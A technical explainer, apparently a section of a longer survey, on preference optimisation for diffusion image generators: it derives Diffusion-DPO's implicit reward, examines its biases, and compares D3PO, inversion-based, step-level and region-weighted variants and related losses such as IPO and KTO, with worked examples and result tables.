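Diffusion-DPO next replaces the unknown trajectories with the forward process, which adds noise to the finished image and can reach any timestep in a single calculation. This substitution would be exact if the policy's denoising perfectly reversed the forward process. Pre-training brings a model closer to that, but no real model achieves it. As Kim and colleagues point out, the substitution makes the noisy images and training targets depend only on the finished images, not on the steps the model takes when it generates. Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Offline Preference Optimization for Rectified Flow with Noise-Tracked Pairs*, add that the noise is newly drawn and unrelated to the noise from which the image was generated. Unlike the use of Jensen's inequality, this substitution does not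 guarantee a bound, and several later methods try to improve on it.

### Why log-ratios become denoising errors

Each denoising step is a Gaussian, and the log-probability of a point under a Gaussian falls with its squared distance from the centre. In one dimension, suppose a step has a standard deviation of 0.1, and the next, cleaner value lies 0.1 from the policy's predicted centre and 0.2 from the reference model's. The log-ratio is

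$$\frac{0.2^2 - 0.1^2}{2 \times 0.1^2} = 1.5,$$

so the policy makes this step about 4.5 times as probable as the reference model does. The log-ratio thus measures which model predicted the step more closely.

For a finished image $x_0$ and a noisy version $x_t$, the forward process gives a distribution for $x_{t-1}$, the slightly cleaner image in between. This distribution, $q(x_{t-1} \mid x_t, x_0)$, is also a Gaussian with a known centre. Averaging the log-ratio over it gives a difference of two KL divergences:

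$$\mathbb{E}_{q}\left[\log \frac{p_\theta(x_{t-1} \mid x_t, c)}{p_{\text{ref}}(x_{t-1} \mid x_t, c)}\right] = D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[q \,\|\, p_{\text{ref}}\big] - D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[q \,\|\, p_\theta\big]$$

Each pair of a winner and a loser requires four such divergences. Diffusion-DPO leaves only the average over $x_{t-1}$ inside the logistic loss, because the Gaussians allow it to be computed exactly, without sampling.

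When the two models use the same step variance $\sigma_t^2$, only the distances between centres remain. A noise-predicting network computes its centre from $x_t$ and the predicted noise, so the distance between centres is proportional to the error in that noise:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[q \,\|\, p_\theta\big] = \omega_t\, \big\|\epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(x_t, t, c)\big\|^2 + \text{constant}, \qquad \omega_t = \frac{(1-\alpha_t)^2}{2\sigma_t^2\, \alpha_t\, (1-\bar\alpha_t)}$$

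Here $\alpha_t = \bar\alpha_t/\bar\alpha_{t-1}$ is the share of the signal's variance that noising step $t$ preserves. The constant is the same for both models, so it cancels.

With the noise schedule of Ho and colleagues and $\sigma_t^2 = 1-\alpha_t$, the weight $\omega_t$ is about 0.5 at the cleanest timestep and 0.01 at the noisiest. Most implementations still treat it as a constant, much as Ho and colleagues dropped the weights from the ordinary denoising loss. *Direct Unlearning Optimization for Robust and Safe Text-to-Image Models* (2024), which uses preference optimisation to remove unsafe content from image generators, gives this derivation line by line and also treats the weight as a constant. Its final formula has a plus sign before the reference model's error on the loser, where the derivation requires a minus.

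### The timestep-wise implicit reward

The result is a reward for one image at one timestep:

$$\hat r_t(c, x_0) = \big\|\epsilon - \epsilon_{\text{ref}}(x_t, t, c)\big\|^2 - \big\|\epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(x_t, t, c)\big\|^2$$

Kang, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Direct Preference Optimization in Diffusion Models*, call this the timestep-wise implicit reward. It is how much better the policy denoises this image, at this noise level, than the reference model does. The Diffusion-DPO loss applies the logistic function to the scaled difference between the winner's reward and the loser's:

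$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{Diffusion-DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(c,\, x_0^w,\, x_0^l),\; t,\; \epsilon^w,\, \epsilon^l} \log \sigma\Big( \beta\, T\, \omega_t \big[ \hat r_t(c, x_0^w) - \hat r_t(c, x_0^l) \big] \Big)$$

Training draws a single random timestep per pair, and the factor $T$ makes up for the others. To score a finished image, for instance to measure implicit reward accuracy, one can average over many timesteps and noise draws:

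$$\hat r_\theta(c, x_0) \approx \beta\, T\; \mathbb{E}_{t,\, \epsilon}\big[ \omega_t\, \hat r_t(c, x_0) \big]$$

With the weights $\omega_t$ included, this formula equals $\beta$ times the difference between the policy's lower bound on the image's log-likelihood and the reference model's. For a language model, the implicit reward is calculated from exact log-probabilities instead of bounds.

Each training step takes a prompt with its winning and losing images, draws a timestep, and adds noise to both images. The policy and the reference model each predict the noise in each image, which takes four forward passes. Because the reference model's errors depend on the timestep and the noise, the reference model normally has to stay in memory and run at every training step, unlike in text. Some versions add the same noise to both images so that random variation in the noise affects them alike.

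The table shows the calculation for one pair, with a combined scale $\beta T \omega_t$ of 2,500. Each error is an average over all the numbers that make up the image.

| Image | Reference model's error | Policy's error | Implicit reward at this timestep |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winner | 0.1004 | 0.1000 | +0.0004 |
| Loser | 0.1201 | 0.1203 | −0.0002 |

The rewards differ by 0.0006, which gives a margin of 1.5 after scaling. The modelled probability that a person prefers the winner is $\sigma(1.5) = 0.82$, and the loss is 0.20.

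The policy's denoising error is 0.0203 lower for the winner than for the loser. But the reference model's error is already 0.0197 lower for the winner, perhaps because the winner has a plain background that makes its noise easier to spot. Only the remaining 0.0006 comes from preference training. Without the comparison to the reference model, plain images would score highly whatever people thought of them, as short and conventional answers do when a method scores text by its raw probability.

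The gradient has the same form as in text. With $s$ for the combined scale and $m$ for the margin, a pair contributes

$$s\, \sigma(-m)\, \Big( \nabla_\theta \big\|\epsilon^w - \epsilon_\theta(x_t^w, t, c)\big\|^2 - \nabla_\theta \big\|\epsilon^l - \epsilon_\theta(x_t^l, t, c)\big\|^2 \Big).$$

The first term is the denoising gradient that supervised fine-tuning would use for the winner. The second is the same gradient for the loser with its sign reversed, so the policy learns to predict that image's noise less well. In the example, the weight $\sigma(-m)$ has dropped from 0.5 to 0.18. The loss depends only on the difference between the rewards, so policy errors of 0.1014 and 0.1217 would produce the same loss, although the policy would then denoise both images worse than the reference model does.

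### Why the scale is in the thousands

Rafailov and colleagues used a $\beta$ of 0.1 for text. Lu and colleagues set it to 2,000 for FLUX.1-dev and 5,000 for Stable Diffusion 3 Medium, two recent image generators. Most of the difference comes from units, so the larger values don't mean that the policy is held to its reference model tens of thousands of times more tightly.

Papers on images often write a single $\beta$ for the whole product $\beta T \omega_t$, and $T$ alone can contribute a factor of 1,000. Whether the error is summed or averaged matters even more. The derivation uses the squared error summed over the whole image, but the error near 0.1 in the example is an average. Stable Diffusion 1.5 denoises a compressed version of the image, called a latent, which has 16,384 numbers for a 512 by 512 pixel image, so an average error of 0.1 is a total of about 1,640. Averaging makes every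 reward 16,384 times smaller, and the single $\beta$ has to be 16,384 times larger to compensate.

Undoing both conversions gives a rough value for the original coefficient. With 1,000 timesteps and a typical $\omega_t$ of 0.005,

$$\beta \approx \frac{2{,}500}{1{,}000 \times 0.005 \times 16{,}384} \approx 0.03,$$

which is close to the values in use for text. The same thing would happen to a language model if developers averaged over tokens. An answer of 200 tokens whose total log-ratio is 5 has an average log-ratio of 0.025 per token, and a $\beta$ of 0.1 would have to become 20 to give the same reward.

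A small scale applied to averaged errors would also leave nothing to keep the policy close to the reference model. As in text, a pair stops affecting the policy only when its margin is large enough to bring the weight close to zero. A margin of 3 requires a reward difference of 0.0012 at a scale of 2,500, but a difference of 30 at a scale of 0.1. The added noise has a variance of 1, so even a network that always predicts zero has an average error of only about 1. The weight would therefore stay near 0.5 while the policy lost its ability to denoise the loser and probably many other images.

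| Combined scale | Margin for a reward difference of 0.0006 | Modelled preference | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.00006 | 0.50 | 0.693 |
| 2,000 | 1.2 | 0.77 | 0.263 |
| 2,500 | 1.5 | 0.82 | 0.201 |
| 5,000 | 3.0 | 0.95 | 0.049 |

### D3PO and the policy's own trajectories

A preference dataset usually contains only finished images, so the forward process has to stand in for the policy's trajectories. If the policy generates the images itself, its trajectories can be saved too. *Using Human Feedback to Fine-tune Diffusion Models without Any Reward Model* (Yang, Tao and colleagues, 2023) introduced a method that uses these saved trajectories, called D3PO (Direct Preference for Denoising Diffusion Policy Optimization).

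GPU memory was a practical reason not to apply DPO to whole trajectories. A trajectory in this setting has 20 to 50 noisy images, and training on one image takes about 6 GB, even with LoRA, a technique that trains only small additions to the network. Training on the whole trajectory at once would take more than 100 GB.

D3PO therefore treats denoising as a series of decisions. The state $s_t$ consists of the prompt, the timestep and the current noisy image, and the action $a_t$ is the choice of the next, slightly cleaner image. The policy generates two images for a prompt, starting both from the same noise, and a person picks the better one. D3PO then applies the DPO loss separately to each step:

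$$\mathcal{L}_t = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[ \log \sigma\left( \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(a_t^w \mid s_t^w)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_t^w \mid s_t^w)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(a_t^l \mid s_t^l)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_t^l \mid s_t^l)} \right) \right]$$

Each probability comes from a Gaussian, so the log-ratio again depends on which model's predicted centre is closer to the target. In D3PO, the target is the noisy image that the sampler produced next, rather than the noise added to a finished image, as in Diffusion-DPO. D3PO does not use the forward process, and the log-ratio of each step is exact. Yang and colleagues use 20 steps and a $\beta$ of 0.1.

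The justification for the loss is weaker than the original DPO argument. Yang and colleagues start from $Q^*(s, a)$, the total reward to expect after taking action $a$ in state $s$, and give the optimal policy as $\pi_{\text{ref}} \exp(Q^*/\beta)$, without a partition function. Those values need not sum to one. The complete formula is

$$Q^*(s, a) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(a \mid s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid s)} + \beta \log Z(s),$$

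where the last term depends on the state and measures how promising the noisy image already is. At the first step both trajectories are in the same state, so the term cancels. After that the two noisy images differ, and it generally doesn't. The log-ratio then shows how good a step was for the image it started from, while the person's choice reflects the image as a whole.

Another assumption is that chance has little effect on the total reward. A person judges the one image that a trajectory produced, but $Q^*$ is an average over all the ways the trajectory could have continued. Yang and colleagues bound the resulting error in the predicted preference, assuming that total rewards follow a normal distribution around $Q^*$. The bound is useful only if the standard deviation is small. Suppose the values of $Q^*$ lie within a range of 1 and the bound must hold with 90% probability. With a standard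 deviation of 0.1, the predicted preference is off by at most 0.02. With a standard deviation of 0.5, the limit is 0.55, which rules out almost nothing. The proof also has gaps, since it treats the average of a ratio as the ratio of two averages and omits a square from Chebyshev's inequality.

The last assumption is that every step of the preferred trajectory is better than the corresponding step of the other one. Yang and colleagues compare this to reinforcement learning for games, where a win counts in favour of every move. The assumption lets them use each human choice 20 times, but it also credits steps that had nothing to do with the choice. If a person picks an image because the hand has five fingers, the steps that determined the background get the same credit. Diffusion-DPO spreads its labels in a similar way, because its upper bound requires a correct ranking at every timestep.

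### What the two methods require

Diffusion-DPO can reuse preferences that others have collected, even for images from a different generator. Kang and colleagues, for example, trained on about 900,000 pairs, covering some 58,000 distinct prompts, from the later release of Pick-a-Pic. D3PO needs new images and new judgements in every round of training. To improve how well images match their prompts, Yang and colleagues ran ten rounds, generating two images for each of 4,000 prompts per round. Sixteen people judged the resulting 40,000 pairs.

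Narrower goals took fewer judgements. To reduce deformed hands, people sorted 1,000 images in each of five rounds, and the researchers assumed that any normal hand was preferable to any deformed one. Experiments on image safety used 1,000 images in each of ten rounds, with one person labelling and another checking. Suitable preference data for goals like these may not exist, and a dataset of general taste such as Pick-a-Pic would not help much. When a formula could replace the human judge, as with making image files larger or smaller, D3PO did about as well as methods that received the actual scores.

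| | Diffusion-DPO | D3PO |
|---|---|---|
| Preference data | Stored pairs of finished images, from any generator | New pairs from the current policy |
| Source of the noisy images | Fresh noise added to the finished image | Trajectories saved during generation |
| Network passes per pair | 4, for one update | 40 to generate and 80 to train, for 20 updates |
| Main assumption | Forward noising resembles the policy's own trajectories | Every step of the preferred trajectory is better |

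The pass counts are derived from the two procedures, assuming 20 denoising steps and excluding the extra passes that many samplers use to strengthen the effect of the prompt. D3PO needs six passes per update and Diffusion-DPO needs four, so the difference in computation is modest. A bigger drawback of D3PO is that people have to keep judging images while the policy trains. Diffusion-DPO still takes a lot of computation when the dataset or the model is large. Lu and colleagues report about 250 GPU-hours on Nvidia H800 chips for Stable Diffusion 3 Medium and about 420 for FLUX.1-dev.

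Using new images has an advantage because the judgements are about what the policy currently produces, as in online DPO for language models. But in the experiments with human judges, Yang and colleagues also replaced the reference model with the newly trained policy after each round. The penalty then limits how far the policy moves within a round, but nothing in the loss keeps it close to the original model over all ten rounds.

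## What errors does the diffusion estimate carry, and how are they reduced?

Diffusion-DPO trains on noisy images that the generator might never have passed through, and it applies one human choice to every timestep. Both practices bias the implicit reward, so averaging over more timesteps and noise draws does not remove the error. Researchers have reduced the first bias by reconstructing or storing the noise behind each image, and the second by labelling individual steps. Two other problems affect training more than they affect the estimate. The reward is much smaller at some timesteps than at others, and a frozen reference model limits how far the policy moves. Most of the reported gains are modest and were measured with automatic scorers.

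### Variance, bias and Jensen's inequality

Scoring an image at a random timestep with random noise adds variance but no bias, so averaging over more draws brings the score closer to its expected value. In training, the same randomness makes individual gradients noisier, but on average they still equal the gradient of the upper bound that Diffusion-DPO minimises.

However, variance also determines how far that bound lies above the original loss. Let $M$ be a pair's margin at a random timestep with random noise. The second derivative of $-\log\sigma$ never exceeds 1/4, so the gap has a limit:

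$$0 \;\le\; \mathbb{E}\big[-\log\sigma(M)\big] - \big(-\log\sigma(\mathbb{E}[M])\big) \;\le\; \tfrac{1}{8}\operatorname{Var}(M)$$

In the earlier example with margins of 3 and −1, the variance is 4, the limit is 0.5, and the actual gap is 0.368. The gap is zero at the start of training, when every margin is zero, and can grow as the margins spread out.

*InPO* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) and the 2026 work on rectified flow by Lu and colleagues rely on the same inequality. The main experiments in both papers compare finished models and do not report the size of the gap the inequality introduces, so it is unclear how much it affects results in practice. Measuring the gap would only require many draws for each pair in a sample.

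### Noise that did not produce the image

Suppose a generator turned a particular sample of noise into a picture of a red barn. Pick-a-Pic stores the picture but not the noise, so Diffusion-DPO adds fresh noise to the picture. This substitution matters little at low noise levels, where the barn is still visible. At high noise levels almost nothing of the barn remains, and the policy would probably produce a different picture from that starting point, but the loss still treats predictions that lead to the barn as correct.

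Inversion methods work backwards from the finished image to noise that could have produced it. They use DDIM, a sampler that can run without adding randomness at each step, so that each starting noise leads to exactly one image. A DDIM step can run approximately in reverse:

$$x_t = \sqrt{\frac{\bar\alpha_t}{\bar\alpha_{t-1}}}\; x_{t-1} + \left(\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t} - \sqrt{\frac{\bar\alpha_t}{\bar\alpha_{t-1}} - \bar\alpha_t}\,\right) \epsilon_\theta(x_{t-1}, t-1)$$

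An exact reversal would need the network's prediction at $x_t$, but $x_t$ is the image being computed. The inversion formula therefore uses the prediction at $x_{t-1}$. The two predictions are close if the steps are small, so inversion becomes more accurate with more steps.

InPO uses inversion to find a noisy image $x_t$ from which the network would reach something close to the finished image in a single prediction. It keeps the four denoising errors of Diffusion-DPO but measures them against the noise that would lead from $x_t$ exactly to $x_0$:

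$$\tau_t = \frac{x_t - \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\, x_0}{\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}}$$

If $x_t$ came from fresh noise, $\tau_t$ would equal that noise and the loss would be the same as the Diffusion-DPO loss. The table gives the median scores that Lu and colleagues report for Stable Diffusion 1.5 on 3,200 test prompts.

| Training | Inversion steps | PickScore | HPS | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 20.72 | 26.65 | – |
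| Diffusion-DPO | – | 21.27 | 27.43 | 204.8 |
| InPO from the base model | 10 | 21.76 | 28.24 | 57.6 |
| InPO from an SFT model | 3 | 21.83 | 28.51 | 36.0 |
| InPO from an SFT model | 10 | 21.89 | 28.52 | 57.6 |
| InPO from an SFT model | 30 | 21.96 | 28.57 | 136.0 |

The version that starts from the base model gives the fairest comparison, because the SFT model has already trained on winning images. Its PickScore lead over Diffusion-DPO is almost as large as Diffusion-DPO's lead over the untrained model. But the InPO runs also used half of Diffusion-DPO's original batch size, so inversion was not the only change. Going from 3 to 30 inversion steps helped only slightly, which suggests that a rough reconstruction is enough. On Stable Diffusion XL (SDXL), InPO's images scored higher than Diffusion-DPO's on HPS for 65.8% of the same prompts, but on CLIP, which measures the match between image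 and text, they scored higher for only 46.9%.

Inversion-DPO, which Li and colleagues developed, reconstructs the whole trajectory. On a trajectory that the policy itself would follow, they treat the policy's step probabilities as constant, and only the reference model's deviation from the policy remains. This reduces the four errors to two:

$$\log \frac{p_\theta(x_{0:T})}{p_{\text{ref}}(x_{0:T})} \;\propto\; \sum_{t=1}^{T} \big\| \epsilon_\theta(x_t, t) - \epsilon_{\text{ref}}(x_t, t) \big\|^2$$

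The winner and the loser each contribute one such sum. Li and colleagues describe the terms as exact, but the trajectory still depends on the approximation behind DDIM inversion. The formula also cannot give an image a negative reward, because a squared difference is never negative. The true log-ratio, however, is negative for any image that the policy has made less probable.

On SDXL, Inversion-DPO reached a PickScore of 0.232, compared with 0.227 for Diffusion-DPO (Li and colleagues report the score on a scale 100 times smaller). On Stable Diffusion 1.5, both methods scored 0.212. Inversion accuracy mattered more than in InPO, as the SDXL score rose from 0.228 with 20 inversion steps to 0.232 with 80. Li and colleagues also report that Inversion-DPO trains more than twice as fast, but this figure covers only training updates and excludes the computation for inversion. The Diffusion-DPO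 model they trained for comparison also scored below the released one.

Storing the original noise avoids inversion altogether. Lu and colleagues do this in PNAPO (Prior Noise-Aware Preference Optimization), a method for rectified flow. Rectified flow is a kind of flow matching in which the path from noise to image is nearly straight, so a point on the path is close to a weighted average of its two ends:

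$$x_t = (1-t)\,x_0 + t\,x_T, \qquad 0 \le t \le 1$$

If $x_T$ is the noise that actually produced the image, every intermediate image can be estimated well without running the network. Existing datasets lack that noise, so the researchers had each model generate two images for each of 20,000 prompts and used a scorer, HPSv2.1, to pick the winner. They prove that the estimate is closer to the true trajectories than one made with fresh noise. The proof assumes that the policy would produce the image from the stored noise, which is true when training begins but becomes less accurate as the policy changes.

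PNAPO also varies $\beta$. A pair whose images have nearly equal scores gets a $\beta$ close to zero and hardly affects training. For all pairs, $\beta$ falls by half between training steps 1,000 and 2,000. Tests on FLUX.1-dev measure the effects of the two changes separately.

| Training | PickScore | HPSv2.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Diffusion-DPO | 22.97 | 30.84 |
| Stored noise only | 23.06 | 31.08 |
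| Varying β only | 23.00 | 30.96 |
| Both | 23.19 | 31.71 |

Stored noise helps by itself, but the combination adds much more than the sum of the separate gains. HPSv2.1 also labelled the training pairs, so PickScore is the more independent measure. PNAPO needed 35 GPU-hours of training on FLUX.1-dev, a twelfth of what Diffusion-DPO needed. However, generating its dataset of 40,000 images at 50 steps each takes an additional two million sampling steps.

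### One verdict for every timestep

An image can lose a preference comparison because the sampler spoiled a hand or a face late in generation, even if its layout was better than the winner's at the earlier, noisier timesteps. Diffusion-DPO still trains the policy to denoise that layout less well. Sampling more noise can't correct this, because the label is wrong for those timesteps in every draw.

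Step-by-step Preference Optimization (SPO) labels each step separately. According to Kim and colleagues, the sampler produces several slightly cleaner candidates from one noisy image, and a reward model trained to judge noisy images picks a winner and a loser. Because the candidates share a starting point, the state-dependent constant that D3PO left out cancels. TailorPO also compares noisy images with a common starting point, but it applies an ordinary reward model to the finished image predicted from each one.

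These methods bring back the explicit reward model that DPO was meant to avoid. SPO also needs a random sampler to produce different candidates, so it does not work directly with the deterministic samplers of flow-matching models. Candidates from a single step differ mostly in texture, lighting and colour, and SPO does little to improve the match between image and prompt.

Kim and colleagues obtain step-level labels without a reward model in Direct Diffusion Score Preference Optimization (DDSPO). They give the frozen reference model both the original prompt $c$ and a degraded version $c^-$, for example with 40% to 70% of its words removed. The reference model's noise prediction for the original prompt becomes the target for the winner, and its prediction for the degraded prompt becomes the target for the loser. The two rewards at timestep $t$ are then

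$$\hat r_t^{\,w} = -\big\|\epsilon_{\text{ref}}(x_t^w, t, c) - \epsilon_\theta(x_t^w, t, c)\big\|^2$$

$$\hat r_t^{\,l} = \big\|\epsilon_{\text{ref}}(x_t^l, t, c^-) - \epsilon_{\text{ref}}(x_t^l, t, c)\big\|^2 - \big\|\epsilon_{\text{ref}}(x_t^l, t, c^-) - \epsilon_\theta(x_t^l, t, c)\big\|^2$$

The winner's reward reaches its maximum of zero when the policy's prediction exactly matches the reference model's. That half of the loss therefore only preserves existing behaviour, and all the change comes from the other half, which pushes the policy away from the degraded prompt. DDSPO fixes the labels, but it doesn't fix the trajectories, because the noisy images still come from fresh noise.

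Kim and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 1.4 once with Diffusion-DPO and once with DDSPO, using the same automatically generated pairs. On GenEval, which tests whether images show the right objects, numbers, colours and positions, the original model scored 0.425, Diffusion-DPO 0.484 and DDSPO 0.505. About three quarters of DDSPO's improvement therefore came from the automatic pairs, and the rest came from its step-level targets. When the researchers replaced each losing image with an unrelated one but kept the degraded prompt, DDSPO still scored 0.489.

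For visual appeal, the source of the labels seems to matter more. On SDXL, SPO had a PickScore of 23.11, DDSPO 22.70 and Diffusion-DPO 22.61. The preference data for both SPO and PickScore came from Pick-a-Pic, which may favour SPO. DDSPO uses no human judgements, so its labels rest on the assumption that fuller or better-worded prompts give better predictions. Neither comparison shows how often a winner's intermediate images are worse than the loser's.

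### Credit within an image

A single preference label is also too coarse for a whole image, because every region gets the same credit as the detail that decided the choice. Most methods for assigning credit by region need masks, object annotations or other vision models. *ToPO* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) derives each region's weight from only the preference pair and the reference model.

Their method, Token-Oriented Preference Optimization, adds the same noise to both images at four fixed timesteps and measures the reference model's denoising error $e_{\text{ref}}$ at every location $s$. The contrast at a location is

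$$D_t(s) = \omega_t\, \big| e_{\text{ref}}^{w}(s, t) - e_{\text{ref}}^{l}(s, t) \big|.$$

Averaging the contrast over the four timesteps shows where the two images differ, and averaging it over locations shows at which noise levels they differ. Many of these differences have nothing to do with the prompt. ToPO therefore gives more weight to regions tied to the words on which the images differ, using the network's cross-attention, which links each word to the parts of the image it influences.

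The resulting location weights $W(s)$ and timestep weight $w(t)$ enter the usual loss:

$$\hat r_t = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{s} W(s)\,\big[e_{\text{ref}}(s,t) - e_\theta(s,t)\big], \qquad \mathcal{L} = -\,\mathbb{E}\log\sigma\big(\beta\, w(t)\,[\hat r_t^{\,w} - \hat r_t^{\,l}]\big)$$

Here $|S|$ is the number of locations. The contrast does not depend on which image won, so it shows where the network responds differently rather than where people saw an improvement. Computing it takes eight extra passes through the reference model for each pair.

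Xu and colleagues tested the weights on Stable Diffusion 1.5 by making them all equal and, separately, by shuffling them.

| Weights | PickScore | ImageReward | GenEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| ToPO | 21.54 | 0.812 | 0.509 |
| Shuffled | 21.38 | 0.741 | 0.493 |
| Equal | 21.24 | 0.769 | 0.471 |

Shuffled weights keep about half of the gain over equal weights on PickScore and GenEval, which suggests that correct placement of the weights doesn't explain the whole gain. Removing only the timestep weights lowers PickScore as much as making all the weights equal. Each result comes from a single run, so random differences between runs could explain some of this pattern. The human evidence is more favourable. In a blind study of SDXL images with 16 participants, ToPO won 63.3% of comparisons with Diffusion-DPO on overall preference, although the two models' PickScores were almost identical.

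### Rewards of unequal size

Kang and colleagues measured the average size of the timestep-wise implicit reward in ten ranges of timesteps, using 500 image pairs for each. It was smallest at the noisiest timesteps. One likely reason is that the added noise is easy to predict when an image is almost entirely noise, so both models make small errors that can differ only slightly. Training therefore gets a weaker signal from the steps that determine an image's overall structure than from those that determine its texture.

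Their first remedy is to draw noisy timesteps more often. Counting $t$ from the noisy end, they sample it with probability

$$P(t) = \frac{\gamma^{\,t}}{\sum_{t'} \gamma^{\,t'}}, \qquad \gamma = 0.9,$$

so each timestep comes up 10% less often than the one before it. With only ten timesteps, the noisiest would have a 15% chance and the cleanest 6%. Oversampling provides more examples from the noisy end but leaves each reward as small as before.

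The second remedy multiplies the reward by a schedule. With $t$ again increasing towards pure noise,

$$\lambda(t) = 1 + \alpha \cdot \text{norm}\!\left(\frac{1}{\sqrt{\text{SNR}(t)}}\right), \qquad \text{SNR}(t) = \frac{\bar\alpha_t}{1-\bar\alpha_t}.$$

SNR is the signal-to-noise ratio, "norm" rescales the values over all timesteps, and $\alpha$ is 1 or 2. If the rescaled values run from 0 to 1, Stable Diffusion's noise schedule and an $\alpha$ of 1 give a $\lambda$ of about 1.1 at timestep 500, 1.35 at 800 and 2 at 1,000. $\lambda$ also scales $\beta$. Without the added 1, $\lambda$ would be close to zero at the least noisy timesteps, and almost nothing would keep the policy close to the reference model there.

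Kang and colleagues use this schedule to make the training signal more even, and accept that it moves the reward further from the likelihood bound. The weight $\omega_t$ in the derivation is largest at the cleanest timestep, but $\lambda$ is largest at the noisiest, so the schedule does not make the reward a more faithful estimate of the log-ratio.

The tests of each component used Stable Diffusion 1.5 and averaged the win rates from five scoring models. Oversampling alone lowered the average from 69.4% to 67.8%. It made almost no difference (76.8% and 77.0%) when the reference model was also updated during training. Adding rescaling to these two changes raised the average to 78.8%, but no test applied rescaling alone, so its separate effect is unclear.

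### Updating the reference model

A frozen reference model limits training, though it causes no error in the estimate. A pair loses its influence once the policy ranks it correctly by a wide enough margin relative to that model. Following work on language models, Kang and colleagues replaced the reference model with a copy of the current policy every $\tau$ iterations. Each replacement resets every reward to zero, so pairs that had stopped affecting the policy influence it again.

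With a replacement every 32 iterations, the policy lost its ability to produce plausible images. Kang and colleagues suggest that the reference model itself had drifted too far from the original model to keep training stable. They therefore estimate its divergence from the original, pre-trained model, $p_{\text{init}}$:

$$D(p_{\text{ref}}, p_{\text{init}}) \approx \Big|\, T\; \mathbb{E}_{x_0,\, t,\, x_t}\Big[ D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[q \,\|\, p_{\text{ref}}\big] - D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[q \,\|\, p_{\text{init}}\big] \Big] \Big|$$

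Here $q$ is the same known distribution over the slightly cleaner image as in the Diffusion-DPO derivation, so the formula amounts to a change in denoising error. The researchers calculate this change on a few winning images from each training batch. Once it exceeds a threshold $\delta$, they stop updating the reference model, and the policy continues to train against the last copy. They chose $\delta$ by experiment, using 0.005 for Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 0.003 for SDXL.

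This difference is a crude measure of KL divergence. It can be negative, which a true KL divergence cannot, so the formula takes its absolute value. It can also be near zero for two very different models if one is better on some images and worse on others. Even so, the threshold worked in tests, where policies trained with updates every 32, 64 or 128 iterations all did better than ordinary Diffusion-DPO.

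Simpler ways of letting the policy move further did not help as much. Lowering $\beta$ from 5,000 to 1,000 left the average win rate at 69.5%, and resetting the reference model to the original whenever it crossed the threshold gave 69.6%. Raising the learning rate fivefold gave only 24.4%. Updating the reference model with the threshold gave 76.8% before any changes to the timesteps, the largest gain from a single component.

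Updating the reference model also changes what the implicit reward measures. The policy's total change from the original model has two parts:

$$\log \frac{p_\theta(x_0 \mid c)}{p_{\text{init}}(x_0 \mid c)} = \log \frac{p_\theta(x_0 \mid c)}{p_{\text{ref}}(x_0 \mid c)} + \log \frac{p_{\text{ref}}(x_0 \mid c)}{p_{\text{init}}(x_0 \mid c)}$$

The training loss uses only the first part, which covers what the policy has learned since the last update. A finished policy can therefore rank the same two images differently depending on whether it is compared with the original model or the last reference copy.

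## Which other losses are built on the implicit reward?

Diffusion-DPO belongs to a family of losses that differ in how they score an output, what kind of judgement they learn from, and what function turns the scores into a loss. DPO scores an output by its log-ratio to the reference model, learns from preference pairs, and applies the logistic loss to the difference between the two scores. Researchers have changed each of these choices, often for language models before image models.

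| Language method | Closest image method | Score | Data | Function |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | Diffusion-DPO | Log-ratio | Pairs | Logistic |
| IPO | Diffusion LAIR | Log-ratio | Pairs (IPO), scored lists (LAIR) | Squared distance from a target |
| KTO | Diffusion-KTO | Log-ratio minus a baseline | Single good or bad labels | Sigmoid |
| SimPO, ORPO | MaPO | Probability without a reference | Pairs | Logistic |
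| EXO | DMPO | Log-ratio | Pairs | Reverse KL divergence |
| ODPO | ArenaPO | Log-ratio | Pairs with an estimated gap | Logistic with a margin |
| SPIN | Diffusion-DRO | Log-ratio | Good examples and the model's own outputs | Logistic (SPIN), clipped linear (DRO) |
| – | DSPO | Log-ratio | Pairs | Score matching |
| – | Linear-DPO | Log-ratio | Pairs | Clipped linear weight |

The table pairs methods by their form, and some of the image methods have a different origin from the language method beside them.

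### IPO and a target for the gap

When preferences are unanimous, DPO's loss keeps falling as the gap between the two rewards grows. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues, who raised this objection, proposed IPO (Identity Preference Optimization), which replaces the logistic loss with a squared distance from a fixed target:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{IPO}} = \mathbb{E}\left[\left(\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid c)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid c)} - \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid c)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid c)} - \frac{1}{2\beta}\right)^2\right]$$

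Multiplying the terms in the bracket by $\beta$ shows that the target gap between the implicit rewards is 0.5, whatever the value of $\beta$. With a $\beta$ of 0.1, the winner's probability relative to the loser's should grow by a factor of $e^5$, or about 150, and no further. A gap of 0.9 gives the same loss as a gap of 0.1, so training narrows the gap when it exceeds 0.5.

If a share $p$ of people prefer one answer, the loss is lowest at an implicit reward gap of $p - 0.5$. A 60% preference gives a gap of 0.1, compared with 0.41 under Bradley-Terry. But a dataset that contains each pair only once gives every pair the same target, however divided people are.

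### Learning from single labels

Many applications collect a thumbs-up or thumbs-down on one output instead of a choice between two. KTO (Kahneman-Tversky Optimization), which Ethayarajh and colleagues introduced in 2024, learns from such labels. It maximises a value for each answer:

$$v(c, y) = \begin{cases} \lambda_D\, \sigma\big(\hat r_\theta(c, y) - z_0\big) & \text{if the answer is good} \\ \lambda_U\, \sigma\big(z_0 - \hat r_\theta(c, y)\big) & \text{if it is bad} \end{cases}$$

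The constants $\lambda_D$ and $\lambda_U$ balance the good and bad labels. KTO has no second answer whose reward it could subtract, so it compares each answer's implicit reward with a baseline $z_0$, which is $\beta$ times an estimate of the policy's KL divergence from the reference model. A good answer gains value when its implicit reward rises above the baseline.

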